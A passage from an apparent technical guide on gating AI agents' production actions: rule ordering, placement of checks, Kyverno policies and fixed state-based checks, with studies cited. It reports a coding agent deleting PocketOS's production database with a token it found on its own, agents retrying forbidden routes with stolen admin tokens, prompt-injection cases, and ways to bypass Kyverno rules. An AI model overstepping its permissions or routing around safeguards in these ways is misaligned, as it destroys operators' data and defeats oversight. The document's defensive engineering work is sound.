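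An allow rule has to check every argument that could make a call unsafe, whereas a deny rule can refuse a call because of just one. For this reason, Claude Code lets deny and ask rules, but not allow rules, match a single named argument. If the shop allows restarts, its rule has to specify the environment, the kind of server and how many servers the call can affect.

A rule can also fail by never matching anything. Google warns that an underscore in the name of a tool server can make policies fail without any message. A deny rule with this fault looks like one that works until something goes wrong. AWS reduces the risk by generating a schema, a description of each tool's arguments and their types, from the list of tools. Every rule must validate against this schema, according to AWS's *Schema constraints*. OpenAI's Codex lets a rule's author include sample commands that should and shouldn't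 match, and checks them when it loads the rules.

The target and the environment should be arguments too. If the restart tool requires a value of "production" or "staging", a rule can test it. If production is the default, a call may omit the environment, and Anthropic notes that in Claude Code a rule about an argument doesn't match when the model leaves that argument out. AgentCore's rules can use the tool's inputs and the caller's identity but no other facts about the system, so determining whether web-3 is the last healthy server requires a check that reads live state.

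Many operations agents have a general tool that runs commands, and rules for that tool have to match the command's text. Azure's patterns can match the arguments of command tools, with an asterisk for any text, but they match only the names of other tools. Text patterns are unreliable as security boundaries because the same action can be written in many ways, and Anthropic calls its own patterns for command arguments "fragile". Codex does somewhat better by comparing a command's separate arguments with the rule's. It also splits simple chains of commands, so that allowing one command doesn't allow a forbidden one chained to it.

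Rules that match command text help catch ordinary mistakes, because an agent that isn't under attack usually writes commands in their standard form. A boundary that must hold also requires narrow tools and permissions.

### Listing the fields and the values

Repairs in Kubernetes are often patches, short documents that change some fields in a workload's definition. A tool that applies patches could in principle change anything in that definition, so a rule that checks only the tool's name is nearly useless.

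k8sGPT, an open-source program that diagnoses Kubernetes clusters, had this problem. GitLab's *k8sGPT has Prompt Injection through its k8sGPT-Operator* reports that its automatic repair feature turned a definition written by the model straight into a new workload without validating it against the original.

k8s LogJedi, a small open-source project that also repairs Kubernetes workloads, uses an allowlist of fields. According to its design record, *ADR 0002*, the model can change the number of copies of a program, and the name, image, environment variables and resource limits of its containers. A container is a packaged program, and its image is the file it starts from. LogJedi removes every other field from the model's patch before applying it, including the startup command, security settings and attached storage. The patch must also target the workload the model was asked to analyse.

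Removing fields has a drawback that isn't discussed in the record. If the model proposes a new image together with the storage it needs, LogJedi applies the image and drops the storage, making a change that neither the model nor a person proposed. Refusing the whole patch would be safer, and engineers could see from the reason for refusal which field they had left off the list.

A listed field also needs a list of permitted values, as the demonstration in k8s LogJedi shows. The user creates a workload that can't start because its image doesn't exist. After the automatic repair, the workload may have a new image such as nginx:latest, and its containers can then become ready. Kubernetes reports a healthy workload, but nginx is a general-purpose web server, not the program that was supposed to run. If the agent made this repair to the online shop, customers would see nginx's welcome page instead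 of the shop.

The patch passes LogJedi's filter because the image is a listed field. A check on the value would have stopped it.

| Listed field | What a bad value could do to the shop | Values the shop could permit |
|---|---|---|
| Number of copies | Zero takes it offline; a thousand runs up the bill | 4 to 12 |
| Container image | Replaces the shop's program with another one | Images that the shop has built and released |
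| Environment variables | Connects the program to the wrong database | A few named settings, each with listed values |
| Resource limits | Too little memory makes the program crash | A range tested in staging |

LogJedi's list also includes the container's name. Kubernetes uses this name to find the container to change, so the gate should accept only the name of a container already in the workload.

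The image is the hardest value to list because it changes with every release. Anyone adding new images by hand will eventually forget one, so the release system can update the list instead. It should identify each image by a fingerprint of its contents, because a label such as "latest" can later refer to a different image.

LogJedi has a list of namespaces in which it may apply patches automatically, but an operator who clears the list to stop all automatic repairs would instead allow them in every namespace. The general settings leave patches to a person by default, while the packaged installer turns on automatic repair for the namespace called "default". According to LogJedi's roadmap, the current version is an early one and tests of the patch filter are future work. The field list is a good design to copy, but there is little evidence yet of how well this implementation works.

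### How allowlists widen

People add to an allowlist when it blocks them and seldom remove anything. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that in June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active command-line users had written at least one allow rule for shell commands by hand. Five per cent allowed any shell command. Another 43 per cent had a rule for an interpreter such as Python, which runs whatever code it receives. Anthropic considers such a rule essentially equivalent to allowing everything. The share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

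Anthropic's sentence doesn't make clear whether the smaller percentages are shares of all active users or only of those who had written an allow rule, but very broad rules are common either way. If they are shares of all active users, about 97 per cent of the rule writers had written a rule with almost no limit. If they are shares of the rule writers, 48 per cent had, which is about a quarter of all active users.

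Anthropic published these figures in an announcement where it argued for replacing most approval requests with a model reviewer, so it had a reason to show that hand-written rules work badly. The figures also describe coding sessions, where a broad rule often risks little more than the user's own files. Production teams may be more careful, but they face the same pressure when an approval request delays their response to an open alert.

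Products make it easy to add a rule while approving a command. When a Claude Code user approves a shell command and chooses not to be asked again, Claude Code saves a rule that applies to later sessions in the same code repository. Anthropic limits the risk by offering this choice only when the request can show everything the rule would permit. Codex also saves such rules for future runs, and it may draft the rule itself when it asks permission to run a command. OpenAI tells users to review the suggested rule carefully. Careful review matters because users are thinking about one command, while the rule may cover hundreds.

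Azure's conversation-level rules are safer in this respect because they cover only one conversation. At the shop, an engineer's approval should apply to one call or one incident, and a permanent rule should go through the same review as a change to the shop's code. The agent's account shouldn't be able to edit the policy. Claude Code's auto mode sets aside the broadest allow rules, but a team shouldn't rely on a product to do this.

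### The shop's policy

The shop gives its agent narrow tools with structured arguments. The gate checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules.

| Verdict | Tool | Condition in production |
|---|---|---|
| Deny | Delete a volume, grant a role, drop a column | Any arguments |
| Ask | Roll back a release, add a column | Any arguments |
| Ask | Set the number of web servers | Below 4 or above 12 |
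| Ask | Any tool that changes a named server | The server is web-1 |
| Allow | Read logs | Logs on the approved list |
| Allow | Restart a web server | One named server |
| Allow | Set the number of web servers | From 4 to 12 |
| Ask | Anything else | No other rule matches |

The deny rules are a second safeguard, since the agent's credential shouldn't have permission to do those three things. The rule for rollbacks has no effect while the default is ask, but it would still send rollbacks to a person if the team later changed the default to deny. The limit on repeated restarts isn't in the table because it depends on the agent's earlier actions, which aren't included in the call.

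TanStack would recommend `deny` as the default here. The shop uses `ask` because an engineer is on call and the most dangerous permissions have already been removed. If nobody responds to an approval request, the gate blocks the call.

The following table shows how the policy handles seven calls. The last column shows the results of the same rules under Azure's order and defaults, for a response plan in Autonomous mode with no hooks. In practice, Azure's patterns can't express a range of numbers, so the limits on servers would need a hook.

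| Call | Matching rules | Shop's gate | Azure's order, Autonomous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the logs of web-3 | Allow | Runs | Runs |
| Restart web-3 | Allow | Runs | Runs |
| Restart web-1 | Allow and ask | Waits for approval | Runs |
| Set the number of web servers to 8 | Allow | Runs | Runs |
| Set the number of web servers to 0 | Ask | Waits for approval | Runs |
| Delete the volume that holds the invoices | Deny | Refused | Refused |
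| Clear the page cache | None | Waits for approval | Runs |

The restart of web-1 matches both an ask rule and an allow rule. The shop's gate checks the ask rule first and holds the call, which gives the engineer a chance to notice that the payments job is running. In Azure's order, the allow rule takes precedence, and switching the plan to Review mode wouldn't change that.

No rule covers the page cache. Clearing it is often the right fix for outdated prices, but on a busy evening it would force every page to load from the database at once. The engineer can approve the call to clear the cache if the shop is quiet, and propose a permanent rule the next day. In Azure's Review mode, the call would wait for approval only if the cache tool normally needed it.

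The two gates differ most when the agent tries to set the number of servers to zero. The call matches the same ask rule in both, but one gate sends the shop's engineer a request, while in the other, with the plan in Autonomous mode, the call is approved automatically and takes the shop offline.

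## Placing the check where every change must pass

The shop's policy blocks requests to delete the volume that holds the invoices, but only if they reach the gate. An agent that can run commands may have several ways to send such a request, and where the gate is placed determines which of them it covers.

### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses to manage reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, gave his account the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, posted on X.

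According to Crane, the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment when it ran into credentials that didn't match. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider, though nobody had asked it to delete anything. It searched for a Railway token (a password for programs) and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains. The agent used it in a single command to send a `volumeDelete` request to Railway's programming interface, or API. Railway deleted the volume, which held production data, in nine seconds without asking for confirmation.

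Railway kept the volume's backups in the same volume, so wiping it deleted them too, as Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* also reported. PocketOS restored a three-month-old copy, and on Saturday morning rental firms had no record of the customers at their counters. Railway later recovered the database, though many early reports had treated the data as permanently lost.

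In Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab agrees with Crane about the token and the single request but disputes his claim that every Railway token had full powers. Abdelwahab says customers could already limit a token to one project or environment, though he admits that the steps for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious. PocketOS's token had the widest access available. He also says that the deletion made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway keeps separate copies at another site.

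Both PocketOS and Cursor had safety rules in writing. When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it listed rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. That explanation is weak evidence of why it acted, since the model composed it afterwards. One of the rules it quoted forbade destructive git commands unless the user asked for them. Git is a version control program, so an agent could have followed the wording of that rule and still deleted the volume.

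As a safeguard, Railway delayed volume deletions by 48 hours, but only when they were requested through its web dashboard. Its API ran them immediately.

### Six places for a rule

A team can put a rule anywhere between the model and the resource.

| Where the rule is | Calls it can check | Calls that get past it | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's instructions | None; the model reads the rule and may follow it | Any call the model makes anyway | Anyone who can edit the file, often including the agent |
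| A hook in the agent's software | Tool calls that the software passes to the hook | Actions inside a script; calls from other programs | Whoever configures the agent |
| A tool server that holds the credential | Calls to the server's own tools | Calls made with any other credential | The server's owner |
| A deployment pipeline | Changes released through the pipeline | Commands sent straight to the live system | Whoever can edit the pipeline's definition |
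| The cluster's admission control | Requests to create, change or delete Kubernetes objects | Changes inside a database; requests to the cloud provider | The cluster's administrators |
| The cloud provider's interface | Every request to the provider, from any program | Changes inside a database or a running machine | The cloud account's administrators and the provider |

At PocketOS, Railway's API was the only place certain to receive the deletion request. A hook on shell commands could have stopped the request if somebody had written a pattern that matched it. A tool server with its own Railway credential would never have received it, because the agent used a different token, and the request didn't go through a pipeline either.

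Railway, however, could not know that the agent's task concerned staging. A check closer to the resource covers more routes but has less information about the task than one closer to the agent. Railway could still have refused the request without knowing the task. If the token had been limited to staging, the request to delete a production volume should have failed whatever the agent had guessed.

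### Written instructions

Many teams put security rules in a file that the agent loads when it starts, such as CLAUDE.md for Claude Code. In *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny*, Yan (2026) examined 481 such public files to find how many of their security rules Claude Code could enforce with a built-in control. A control counted as a match only if it covered the same action, target, condition and approver as the rule. Only 4.4 per cent of the rules had a match under the strictest standard, and about 16 per cent under the loosest. For example, a deny rule can enforce "Do not run rails credentials" by blocking that command, but no built-in control can enforce "Never commit secrets or tokens" because none reads what is in a commit.

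Teams could enforce some of the remaining rules with code, since Yan didn't count hooks and other custom-programmed checks. The sample came from a GitHub search ranked by relevance, and Yan's method found only about two thirds of the security rules in the files. The exact percentages therefore matter less than the fact that both kinds of rule look the same in the files, and a developer who writes "never" isn't told whether anything will enforce it.

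Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, set out to compare a rules file with an enforced gate. Four coding agents worked in small repositories under three conditions: with no rules file, with a rules file of about 300 words, and with a neutral file of similar length. Three of the agents (Claude Code, Codex, and OpenCode running a DeepSeek model) also met four boundaries, each in five repositories:

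- A service refused a request, but its documentation described an older route marked "do not use".
- A powerful token lay in a file the task didn't need, near instructions for a destructive administrator's command.
- Text in the material the agent had to read told it to send its own token to another address.
- A file recommended an invented software package for a job that needed none.

Dhuri switched off the agents' own permission prompts. For the first three boundaries, he built a gate in front of an imitation of the service. The gate compared each request with a fixed list, without using a model, and blocked and recorded the forbidden ones. He had planned to run the first two conditions both with and without the gate, but because of an error in his script, they ran only with it. The neutral file ran only without the gate.

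| Boundary | No file, with gate | Rules file, with gate | Neutral file, no gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden route | 1 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 1 of 15 |
| Destructive command | 0 of 15 | 1 of 15 | 3 of 15 |
| Planted instruction | 2 of 15 | 1 of 15 | 3 of 15 |
| Planted package (never gated) | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 1 of 15 |

The table shows the number of runs in which an agent made the forbidden request or added the package. With the gate in place, OpenCode made all the attempts, 11 requests in 5 of 90 runs, and the gate blocked every one. Without the gate, forbidden requests reached the service in 7 of 45 runs, though the service itself refused them in 3 of those 7.

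Three attempts without the rules file and two with it are too few to show whether the file changed what the agents did, and the runs that would have answered the question never took place. Dhuri's plan required at least 20 runs per condition for a verdict, so he couldn't reach one on any of his four hypotheses about the boundaries. The gate's perfect record is also less impressive than it sounds, because Dhuri knew every forbidden request in advance and put it on the list.

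One of the smaller results resembles the PocketOS case. Without the rules file, OpenCode used a token it had found in all five runs at the destructive boundary. The rules file told it never to use a credential it hadn't been given for the task. With that file, the token didn't reach the service in any of the five runs, but OpenCode tried an administrator's token once, and the gate blocked it. Five runs are too few to prove much, but the results fit the view that a written rule makes dangerous calls rarer without preventing them.

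The file also lowered Codex's score on Dhuri's hidden programming tests from 99.0 per cent to 67.7 per cent, because Codex applied a line about repeated requests more strictly than the tests allowed. The other three agents' scores changed by less than 2.5 points. Codex's reading was defensible, so the same sentence can lead different agents to follow different rules.

### Hooks before and after the call

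A hook avoids that problem when it runs as ordinary code, but only a before-call hook, which receives the proposed call before it runs, can stop the call. An after-call hook receives the call and its result. As Microsoft's *Agent Hooks* explains, it can't stop a command from deleting anything, because the command has already run. It can still record the call, raise an alarm or keep the result from the agent. If the shop's agent deleted the volume and an after-call hook "blocked" the call, the hook would keep the confirmation message from the agent, but the shop's invoices would still be gone.

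This mistake is easy to make in Azure. Its web portal lets administrators create after-call hooks and hooks that check the agent's final answer, but they need the API or a configuration file to create a before-call hook. If they leave out the required field that lists which tools a before-call hook applies to, Azure saves the hook but never runs it.

The main agent can also start child agents, which in Azure don't inherit the main agent's own hooks. They do inherit any hook an administrator sets for the whole installation. But hooks run in a fixed order, and one that sends a call to a person for approval ends the sequence. If the person approves the call, a later hook that would have blocked it never runs.

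Even a hook that runs every time receives only the tool call. *Kairos* (2026), which describes a monitor at the edge of the agent's isolated machine, points out that checks on tool calls "see only the actions an agent declares". If the shop's agent asks to run `cleanup.sh`, the hook receives the script's name but not the command inside the script that deletes the volume.

*AgentBouncer* (2026) checks the running tool's system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system for such things as files and network connections. It can block one harmful step and let the rest of the script continue. A prepared profile covers the expected requests, but a language model judges the others, so only part of the check follows fixed rules. Like a sandbox, the method may also fail to distinguish restarting a cloud resource from deleting it, since both requests travel over encrypted connections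 to the same provider.

Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, found another weakness in the approval steps of agent frameworks, the libraries that developers use to build agents. Five of the six frameworks tested could pause for approval before an action, but in all five the pause stopped only that action, and another action from the same step went ahead. Suppose the shop's agent proposes in one step to reduce the web servers to four, which the policy allows, and to roll back the release, which needs approval. The engineer presses Deny and expects nothing to change, but the shop is already running on four servers.

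This fault matters only when a model proposes such actions together. In Khan's tests with live models, the fault let an action through in 215 of 1,200 runs. On more natural customer service tasks, the models made their changes one at a time and the fault didn't appear. Khan's remedy is a program outside the framework that holds every change from a run while a decision is pending. The program added about a millisecond to each change, but it works only if every change goes through it.

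### Tool servers and deployment pipelines

A tool server can hold the credential, so that the agent gets tools but no password. Railway offers such a server. The user signs in through a browser and chooses which projects the agent can reach, and no token stays on the disk. Abdelwahab argues that "it's not possible for an agent to go rogue" because the tools are predefined.

That claim is too strong. If PocketOS had connected its agent to this server, the old token would still have been in the unrelated file, and the same command would have worked. A predefined tool can be destructive too. The server is a boundary only if the agent can't reach any other credential for the same systems. Ensuring this takes some care, as Dhuri's experiment unintentionally showed. His test program left four companies' API keys where every agent could read them, and one agent printed all four.

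A deployment pipeline, the program that tests and releases changes, suits schema changes and new releases because they exist as text before they take effect. The agent can write the change, a second person can review it, and the pipeline can apply it with a credential that the agent never holds. Urgent repairs, such as restarting a stuck server, rarely go through a pipeline, so a team that relies on this check alone leaves them uncovered. Teams also tend to keep the pipeline's definition in the repository that it releases, so an agent that can edit and merge that file can remove the review step.

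### A Kyverno rule for named databases

In Kubernetes, admission control examines a request to create, change or delete an object after checking the caller's permissions and before carrying out the request. It applies equally to an engineer's command, a pipeline's release and an agent's tool call. Kyverno is an open-source program that adds rules at this point. If the shop ran its databases in a Kubernetes cluster, this rule would refuse to delete two of them or the storage they use:

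```yaml
apiVersion: kyverno.io/v1
kind: ClusterPolicy
metadata:
  name: keep-shop-databases
spec:
  background: false
  rules:
    - name: refuse-deletion
      match:
        any:
          - resources:
              kinds:
                - StatefulSet
                - PersistentVolumeClaim
              namespaces:
                - shop
              names:
                - "orders-db"
                - "customers-db"
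                - "data-orders-db-*"
                - "data-customers-db-*"
      validate:
        failureAction: Enforce
        message: "The shop's policy forbids deleting this database."
        deny:
          conditions:
            any:
              - key: "{{ request.operation }}"
                operator: Equals
                value: DELETE
```

The `match` block selects objects by kind, namespace and name. A `PersistentVolumeClaim` is a database's claim on its storage, and the asterisk stands for the number that Kubernetes adds to each claim's name. The `deny` block refuses requests to delete these objects. With `Enforce`, Kyverno blocks the request, whereas `Audit` would only report it. The two settings are easy to confuse in a long file, so the shop should try deleting a disposable object with a matching name before it trusts the rule.

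The rule is a denylist, so a new database called payments-db would have no protection until somebody added its name. The rule also covers only one way of losing a database. The agent could reduce orders-db to zero copies, which Kubernetes treats as an update rather than a deletion. It could connect to the database and drop its tables, which doesn't go through Kubernetes' admission control. With a credential for the cloud provider, it could delete the underlying disk. Another Kyverno rule could stop the update, but the other two routes need restrictions in the database and in the cloud account.

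### Complete mediation and the formal guarantee

A gate has complete mediation if every path to an action passes its check. Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, take the principle from security research of the 1970s and use it to state a guarantee for what they call a command gate. Their gate has a finite set of action types, *A*, and a function, σ, that gives a verdict on each proposal:

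σ(action, parameters, context) = allow or deny

The context includes facts such as the caller's identity. The model chooses an action from *A* and fills in its parameters, the check σ allows or denies the proposal, and a trusted program turns an allowed proposal into a real command. According to the theorem, nothing the model writes can cause the system to run an action outside *A*, or one that σ denies, provided that σ is fixed and every action goes through it.

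The theorem follows almost directly from those assumptions. If an action can run only when a function allows it, and no argument from the model can change the function's output, then a denied action can't run. The last of those assumptions is hard to satisfy. At PocketOS, even a flawless σ in front of the agent's Railway tools would not have received the command.

*CONTINUITY* (2026), which describes a system of signed permits for agents' actions, includes a test that opens a direct route around the gate. The forbidden action then takes place, even though every permit check on the normal route still works. It is also easy to overestimate how many routes a gate covers. *Governed MCP* (2026), which puts a gate in an operating system's kernel, first claimed to cover all of 123 paths. The claim was withdrawn after a later count found 59 paths, of which the gate covered 43.

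In *Before the Tool Call*, Uchibeke (2026) tested a gate on an AI banking agent that members of the public tried to talk into making unauthorised transfers. Under a permissive policy, 588 of 788 attempts (74.6 per cent) succeeded. Under the strictest policy, none of 879 did. In several sessions people persuaded the model to request a transfer, but the gate refused it. However, the strictest policy gave the agent no capabilities and a spending limit of zero, so the test doesn't show whether the gate could separate good transfers from bad ones. Uchibeke, who founded the company that makes the gate, acknowledges that it protects only if the agent's framework actually calls the hook.

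The guarantee doesn't make allowed actions safe, either. Bhattarai and Vu note that someone with permission to send email can still send a harmful message. The shop's policy lets the agent reduce the number of web servers to four, so σ would allow that even on the busiest evening of the year. A mistaken approval also gets through. *Agenra* (2026), a gate with a mathematically verified core, checks that an approval exists and that the agent hasn't already used it, but can't check whether the reviewer was right to give it.

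The shop can come close to complete mediation by combining controls in several places. It puts its allow, ask and deny rules in a tool server that holds the agent's only production credential. It runs the agent on a machine that can connect to that server but not to the cloud provider, so a stray token found on the disk is useless from there. The server's credential still has no permission to delete volumes.

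### Keeping exceptions away from the agent

The shop will eventually want to delete an old database, so its gate needs a way to make exceptions. Anyone who can grant an exception can do whatever the rule forbids, so an agent with that right can get past a refusal by running one more command.

Agents do look for another way after a refusal. In one of Dhuri's runs, OpenCode sent seven requests to the forbidden route, using four kinds of web request. One of the seven used an administrator's token from a backup file. An agent that could also write exceptions might well have written one next, and the exception could have looked like an ordinary step in the repair.

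An agent with enough permissions could get around a Kyverno rule in four ways. It could edit the rule, delete it, or create a `PolicyException`, which exempts chosen resources from the rule. It could also delete the registration that tells Kubernetes to send changes to Kyverno at all. Kubernetes doesn't let programs such as Kyverno check changes to these registrations, so no Kyverno rule can protect them. The cluster's own permissions have to block all four actions.

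A person should grant exceptions from an account whose credentials the agent can't reach. Each exception should name one action and one resource, and expire after a short time or a single use. *Agenra* has a suitable mechanism for single use. It marks an approval as used before the tool runs, so a second deletion would need a second approval.

### When the gate itself fails

If a gate crashes, responds too slowly or loses its connection, it fails open if calls run unchecked and fails closed if they don't run. Azure's hooks fail open by default. If a hook's script crashes or exceeds its time limit, normally 30 seconds, the call goes ahead unless an administrator has set `failMode` to `block`. Microsoft recommends `block` for any hook that matters to security. When a hook uses a language model instead of a script, Azure also allows the call if the model's reply lacks the expected yes-or-no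 field.

Attackers can cause some of these failures on purpose. In Uchibeke's test, 173 of the gate's 2,419 refusals were for requests it couldn't evaluate, for example because a required field was missing. The gate failed closed, whereas one that failed open would have let those requests through.

Production changes should therefore fail closed, but this can block repairs during an emergency. A fault that takes down the shop's cluster may take down Kyverno too. If Kubernetes rejects every request that Kyverno can't check, it may reject the repair that would bring Kyverno back. The shop can reduce this risk by running several copies of Kyverno and configuring Kubernetes to send it only requests for objects that its rules cover. Engineers also need an alarm for when the gate stops responding, and an emergency account that bypasses the gate, with its credentials stored where the agent can't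 reach them.

While the gate is down, the shop leaves restarts to the engineer, even though the policy allows the agent to make them. The gate counts restarts, and without that count nothing would stop the agent from restarting the same server all night. The agent can still read logs through a separate read-only credential.

A timeout also leaves the agent uncertain whether its change took place. Khan found that some frameworks reported a timeout even though the action went on to finish, and that some ran an action twice when they resumed after a pause. The agent should read the system's current state before it tries again. The shop can also design its tools so that a repeated call does less harm. Sending two requests to add two web servers adds four, but sending two requests to set the number to eight still leaves eight.

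## What a fixed check can decide

Bhattarai and Vu's theorem holds whatever the function σ allows, so a gate that every change must pass can still enforce a bad rule. What σ can read determines whether a good rule is possible.

Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, define a fixed check as a function of three inputs:

g(tool name, arguments, state) → allow or reject

The state is what the live system's records show when the agent makes the call. The function reads the state without changing it and calls no language model. If several checks apply, they run in a set order and the first rejection stops the call. The rules in the shop's policy don't read the state.

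A fixed check gives the same verdict whenever it gets the same inputs, so an engineer can investigate why it refused a restart by running it again on the recorded inputs. She can also test it on hundreds of invented states in a second. Writing in a log that the administrator has approved a restart doesn't change the verdict, because the check depends on the number of healthy servers.

That protection fails if the agent supplies the state. An agent that has read a misleading log could pass on a false count, so the gate has to fetch the count itself. The records the gate reads also need protection, because anyone who can mark a broken server as healthy can change the gate's decision without sending the agent anything.

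A fixed check can enforce the wrong policy, and it then makes the same mistake every time. *ToolGuardian* (2026), which describes a gate with rules written in a logic language, warns that a wrong rule or a missing exception still produces a wrong decision.

### Restarting the shop's web service

The shop has six web servers, and its agent may restart five of them without asking. The engineers want a restart only if the server is on their list, at least three servers are healthy, no release is running and no web server has restarted in the last 30 minutes. In Python, the check could look like this:

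```python
RESTARTABLE = {"web-2", "web-3", "web-4", "web-5", "web-6"}

def check_restart(args, state):
    if args["server"] not in RESTARTABLE:
        return "reject: server not on the list"
    if state["healthy_servers"] < 3:
        return "reject: fewer than three healthy servers"
    if state["release_running"]:
        return "reject: release in progress"
    if state["minutes_since_restart"] < 30:
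        return "reject: recent restart"
    return "allow"
```

If the monitoring system supplies no count of healthy servers, the function stops with an error, which the shop's gate treats as a rejection.

Suppose the agent asks to restart web-3 at 3:47 a.m. and again at 3:59.

| Input | 3:47 a.m. | 3:59 a.m. |
|---|---|---|
| Server | web-3, on the list | web-3, on the list |
| Healthy servers | 5 | 2 |
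| Release running | No | No |
| Last restart | 9 hours ago | 12 minutes ago |
| Verdict | Allow | Reject: fewer than three healthy servers |

The first restart met every condition but rested on a wrong diagnosis. A slow query was holding the database's connections, and web-3 was the first server to run out, but the agent had diagnosed a memory leak in web-3. The restart gave web-3 fresh connections for a few minutes while the other servers failed in turn. The check could not reject this restart because none of its inputs concerned the cause of the fault. It did prevent a second useless restart, and its rejection can alert the engineer on call.

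The condition on healthy servers is also slightly wrong. The engineers worded it carelessly, and the code implements it as written. If exactly three servers are healthy, the check lets the agent restart one of them, which leaves two. If web-3 is already down, the check may block its restart even though restarting it would not reduce service to customers. A better rule would reject the restart of a healthy server unless at least three others were healthy.

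The state can change between the check and the restart. If two agents ask to restart web-3 and web-4 at the same time, both checks may find five healthy servers and no recent restart, and then both restarts will run. The gate can prevent this by handling one restart at a time and recording each before it checks the next.

When someone else may have changed a resource since the agent read it, *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) recommends testing the relevant facts at the moment the agent makes its own change. Rejecting any call if the resource's version number has changed since the read is simpler, but it also blocks safe calls. In the paper's example, a routine audit entry and a failed validation both change a data snapshot's version number, but only the failed validation makes the snapshot unsafe to use.

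### Four checks on an airline agent

Reddy and colleagues measured how fixed checks affect an agent's work as a whole, using the airline tasks of τ²-bench, a customer service benchmark. In these tasks, a simulated customer asks for help with a booking. The agent has the airline's policy in its instructions and tools that change the booking database, but the tools don't enforce the policy. For example, the cancellation tool cancels any existing reservation, whether or not its fare allows it. In 78 per cent of the failures, the database ended up wrong although no tool had reported an error.

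The team wrote four checks by hand and ran each of 50 tasks five times without them and five times with them. OpenAI's inexpensive gpt-4o-mini succeeded in 74 of 250 runs without the checks (29.6 per cent) and in 105 of 250 with them (42.0 per cent). In a replication with 15 new runs per task, the gain was 12.3 percentage points, compared with 12.4 in the first experiment. The agent also became more consistent, with its estimated chance of succeeding in all five runs of a task rising from 8 to 26 per cent.

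Most of the gain came from the tasks where a check rejected something. On those 26 tasks, success rose from 13.8 to 33.1 per cent. On the other 24, it rose by 5 percentage points, which could be chance.

The team then compared each rejected call with the benchmark's correct solution.

| Check | What it rejects | Rejections | Correct rejections | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | Cancelling a booking that doesn't qualify | 161 | 161 | 100% |
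| Read before write | Changing a record the agent hasn't read | 90 | 70 | 78% |
| Baggage | Removing bags, or charging wrongly for them | 42 | 2 | 5% |
| Passenger count | Changing the number of passengers | 9 | 9 | 100% |

Precision is the share of rejections that were correct. The baggage check applied its rule consistently, but its precision was 5 per cent, and 40 of its 42 rejections stopped a change that the correct solution makes. Precision doesn't give the false block rate, which also depends on how many acceptable calls the check let through.

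Reddy and colleagues credit the cancellation check with almost all of the improvement, but their evidence for this is weaker than their evidence for the improvement itself. When they removed each of the five checks in turn, only removing the cancellation check lowered success. The drop was 2 points, much less than the 12-point improvement, and they give no margin of error for it.

Reading the state helped on one task in which the customer gives false information to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. Agents without the checks solved this task at most once in 16 runs, and agents with them solved it all 16 times, because the cancellation check used the booking record rather than the customer's claims. A rejection doesn't always lead to success, though. On another task, the agent kept getting the same rejection and failed all five times.

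With a stronger model, gpt-5.2, success rose from 61.2 to 71.6 per cent. Nobody has replicated this result, and the 95 per cent interval for the gain runs from 0.4 to 20.8 points, so the true gain could be close to zero. The team also tested the checks on the same tasks it wrote them for, and never tried stating the four rules more forcefully in the agent's instructions. Part of the gain may come from the explanation given with each rejection, which the agent could use to plan again.

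Fixed checks add little where the tools already enforce the policy. In the benchmark's retail tasks, the cancellation tool returns an error if an order is no longer pending, so an extra check can only repeat that test or get it wrong. On eight retail tasks, the agent succeeded in 40 of 64 runs without the checks and 37 of 64 with them, a difference that could be due to chance. The team traced most of the drop to a bug that rejected corrected requests the tool would have accepted. A company that owns the tool can therefore put the rule inside it, which also covers callers that don't go through the agent's gate.

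### Compiling a written policy into checks

Writing fixed checks by hand takes an engineer's time. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a compiler that generates them from a written policy. The compiler splits the policy into clauses, and a language model matches each clause to a condition from a prepared list and to the tools the clause should govern. Ordinary code then tests each proposed rule, repairs or discards the faulty ones, and produces the final set of checks, which run without a language model.

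The tests matter because many of the model's rules could not have worked. Yu and colleagues found structural faults in 37 per cent of the proposed airline rules and 13 per cent of the retail ones. For example, the retail policy requires the agent to identify the customer first. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was identified, including the two tools that identify customers, so the agent could never have used any of them. In a separate trial without the tests, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could not work.

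A rule can also pass those tests and mean the opposite of the policy. A telephone company's policy told the agent to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment, but the compiled rule prohibited payment requests while a bill was overdue. Yu and colleagues found the error by replaying recorded conversations. The rule would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests made in successful runs. The shop could also replay last year's restarts through a new check.

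They then tested the compiled checks on τ²-bench with the open-weight model gemma-4-26B and counted how many of the agent's changes broke a policy clause from a separate, hand-written list.

| Measure | Airline, no checks | Airline, with checks | Retail, no checks | Retail, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes that broke a listed clause | 66.3% | 2.6% | 30.8% | 6.9% |
| Tasks completed | 39.2% | 47.6% | 52.4% | 50.2% |

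The airline agent also made a third as many changes with the checks in place, 116 instead of 353. Neither difference in the share of tasks completed was statistically significant. The violation rates also depend on which rules the list contains. More than half of the remaining retail violations concerned two clauses for which the compiler had produced no rule. The checks also blocked some actions that the policy permits, such as cabin upgrades on basic economy tickets.

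Yu and colleagues also built a model verifier that read the whole conversation before each change, and compared it with the compiled airline checks.

| Measure | Compiled checks | Model verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 47.6% | 47.2% |
| Model calls for verdicts, 250 runs | 0 | 347 |
| Average length of a run | 21.3 seconds | 37.1 seconds |

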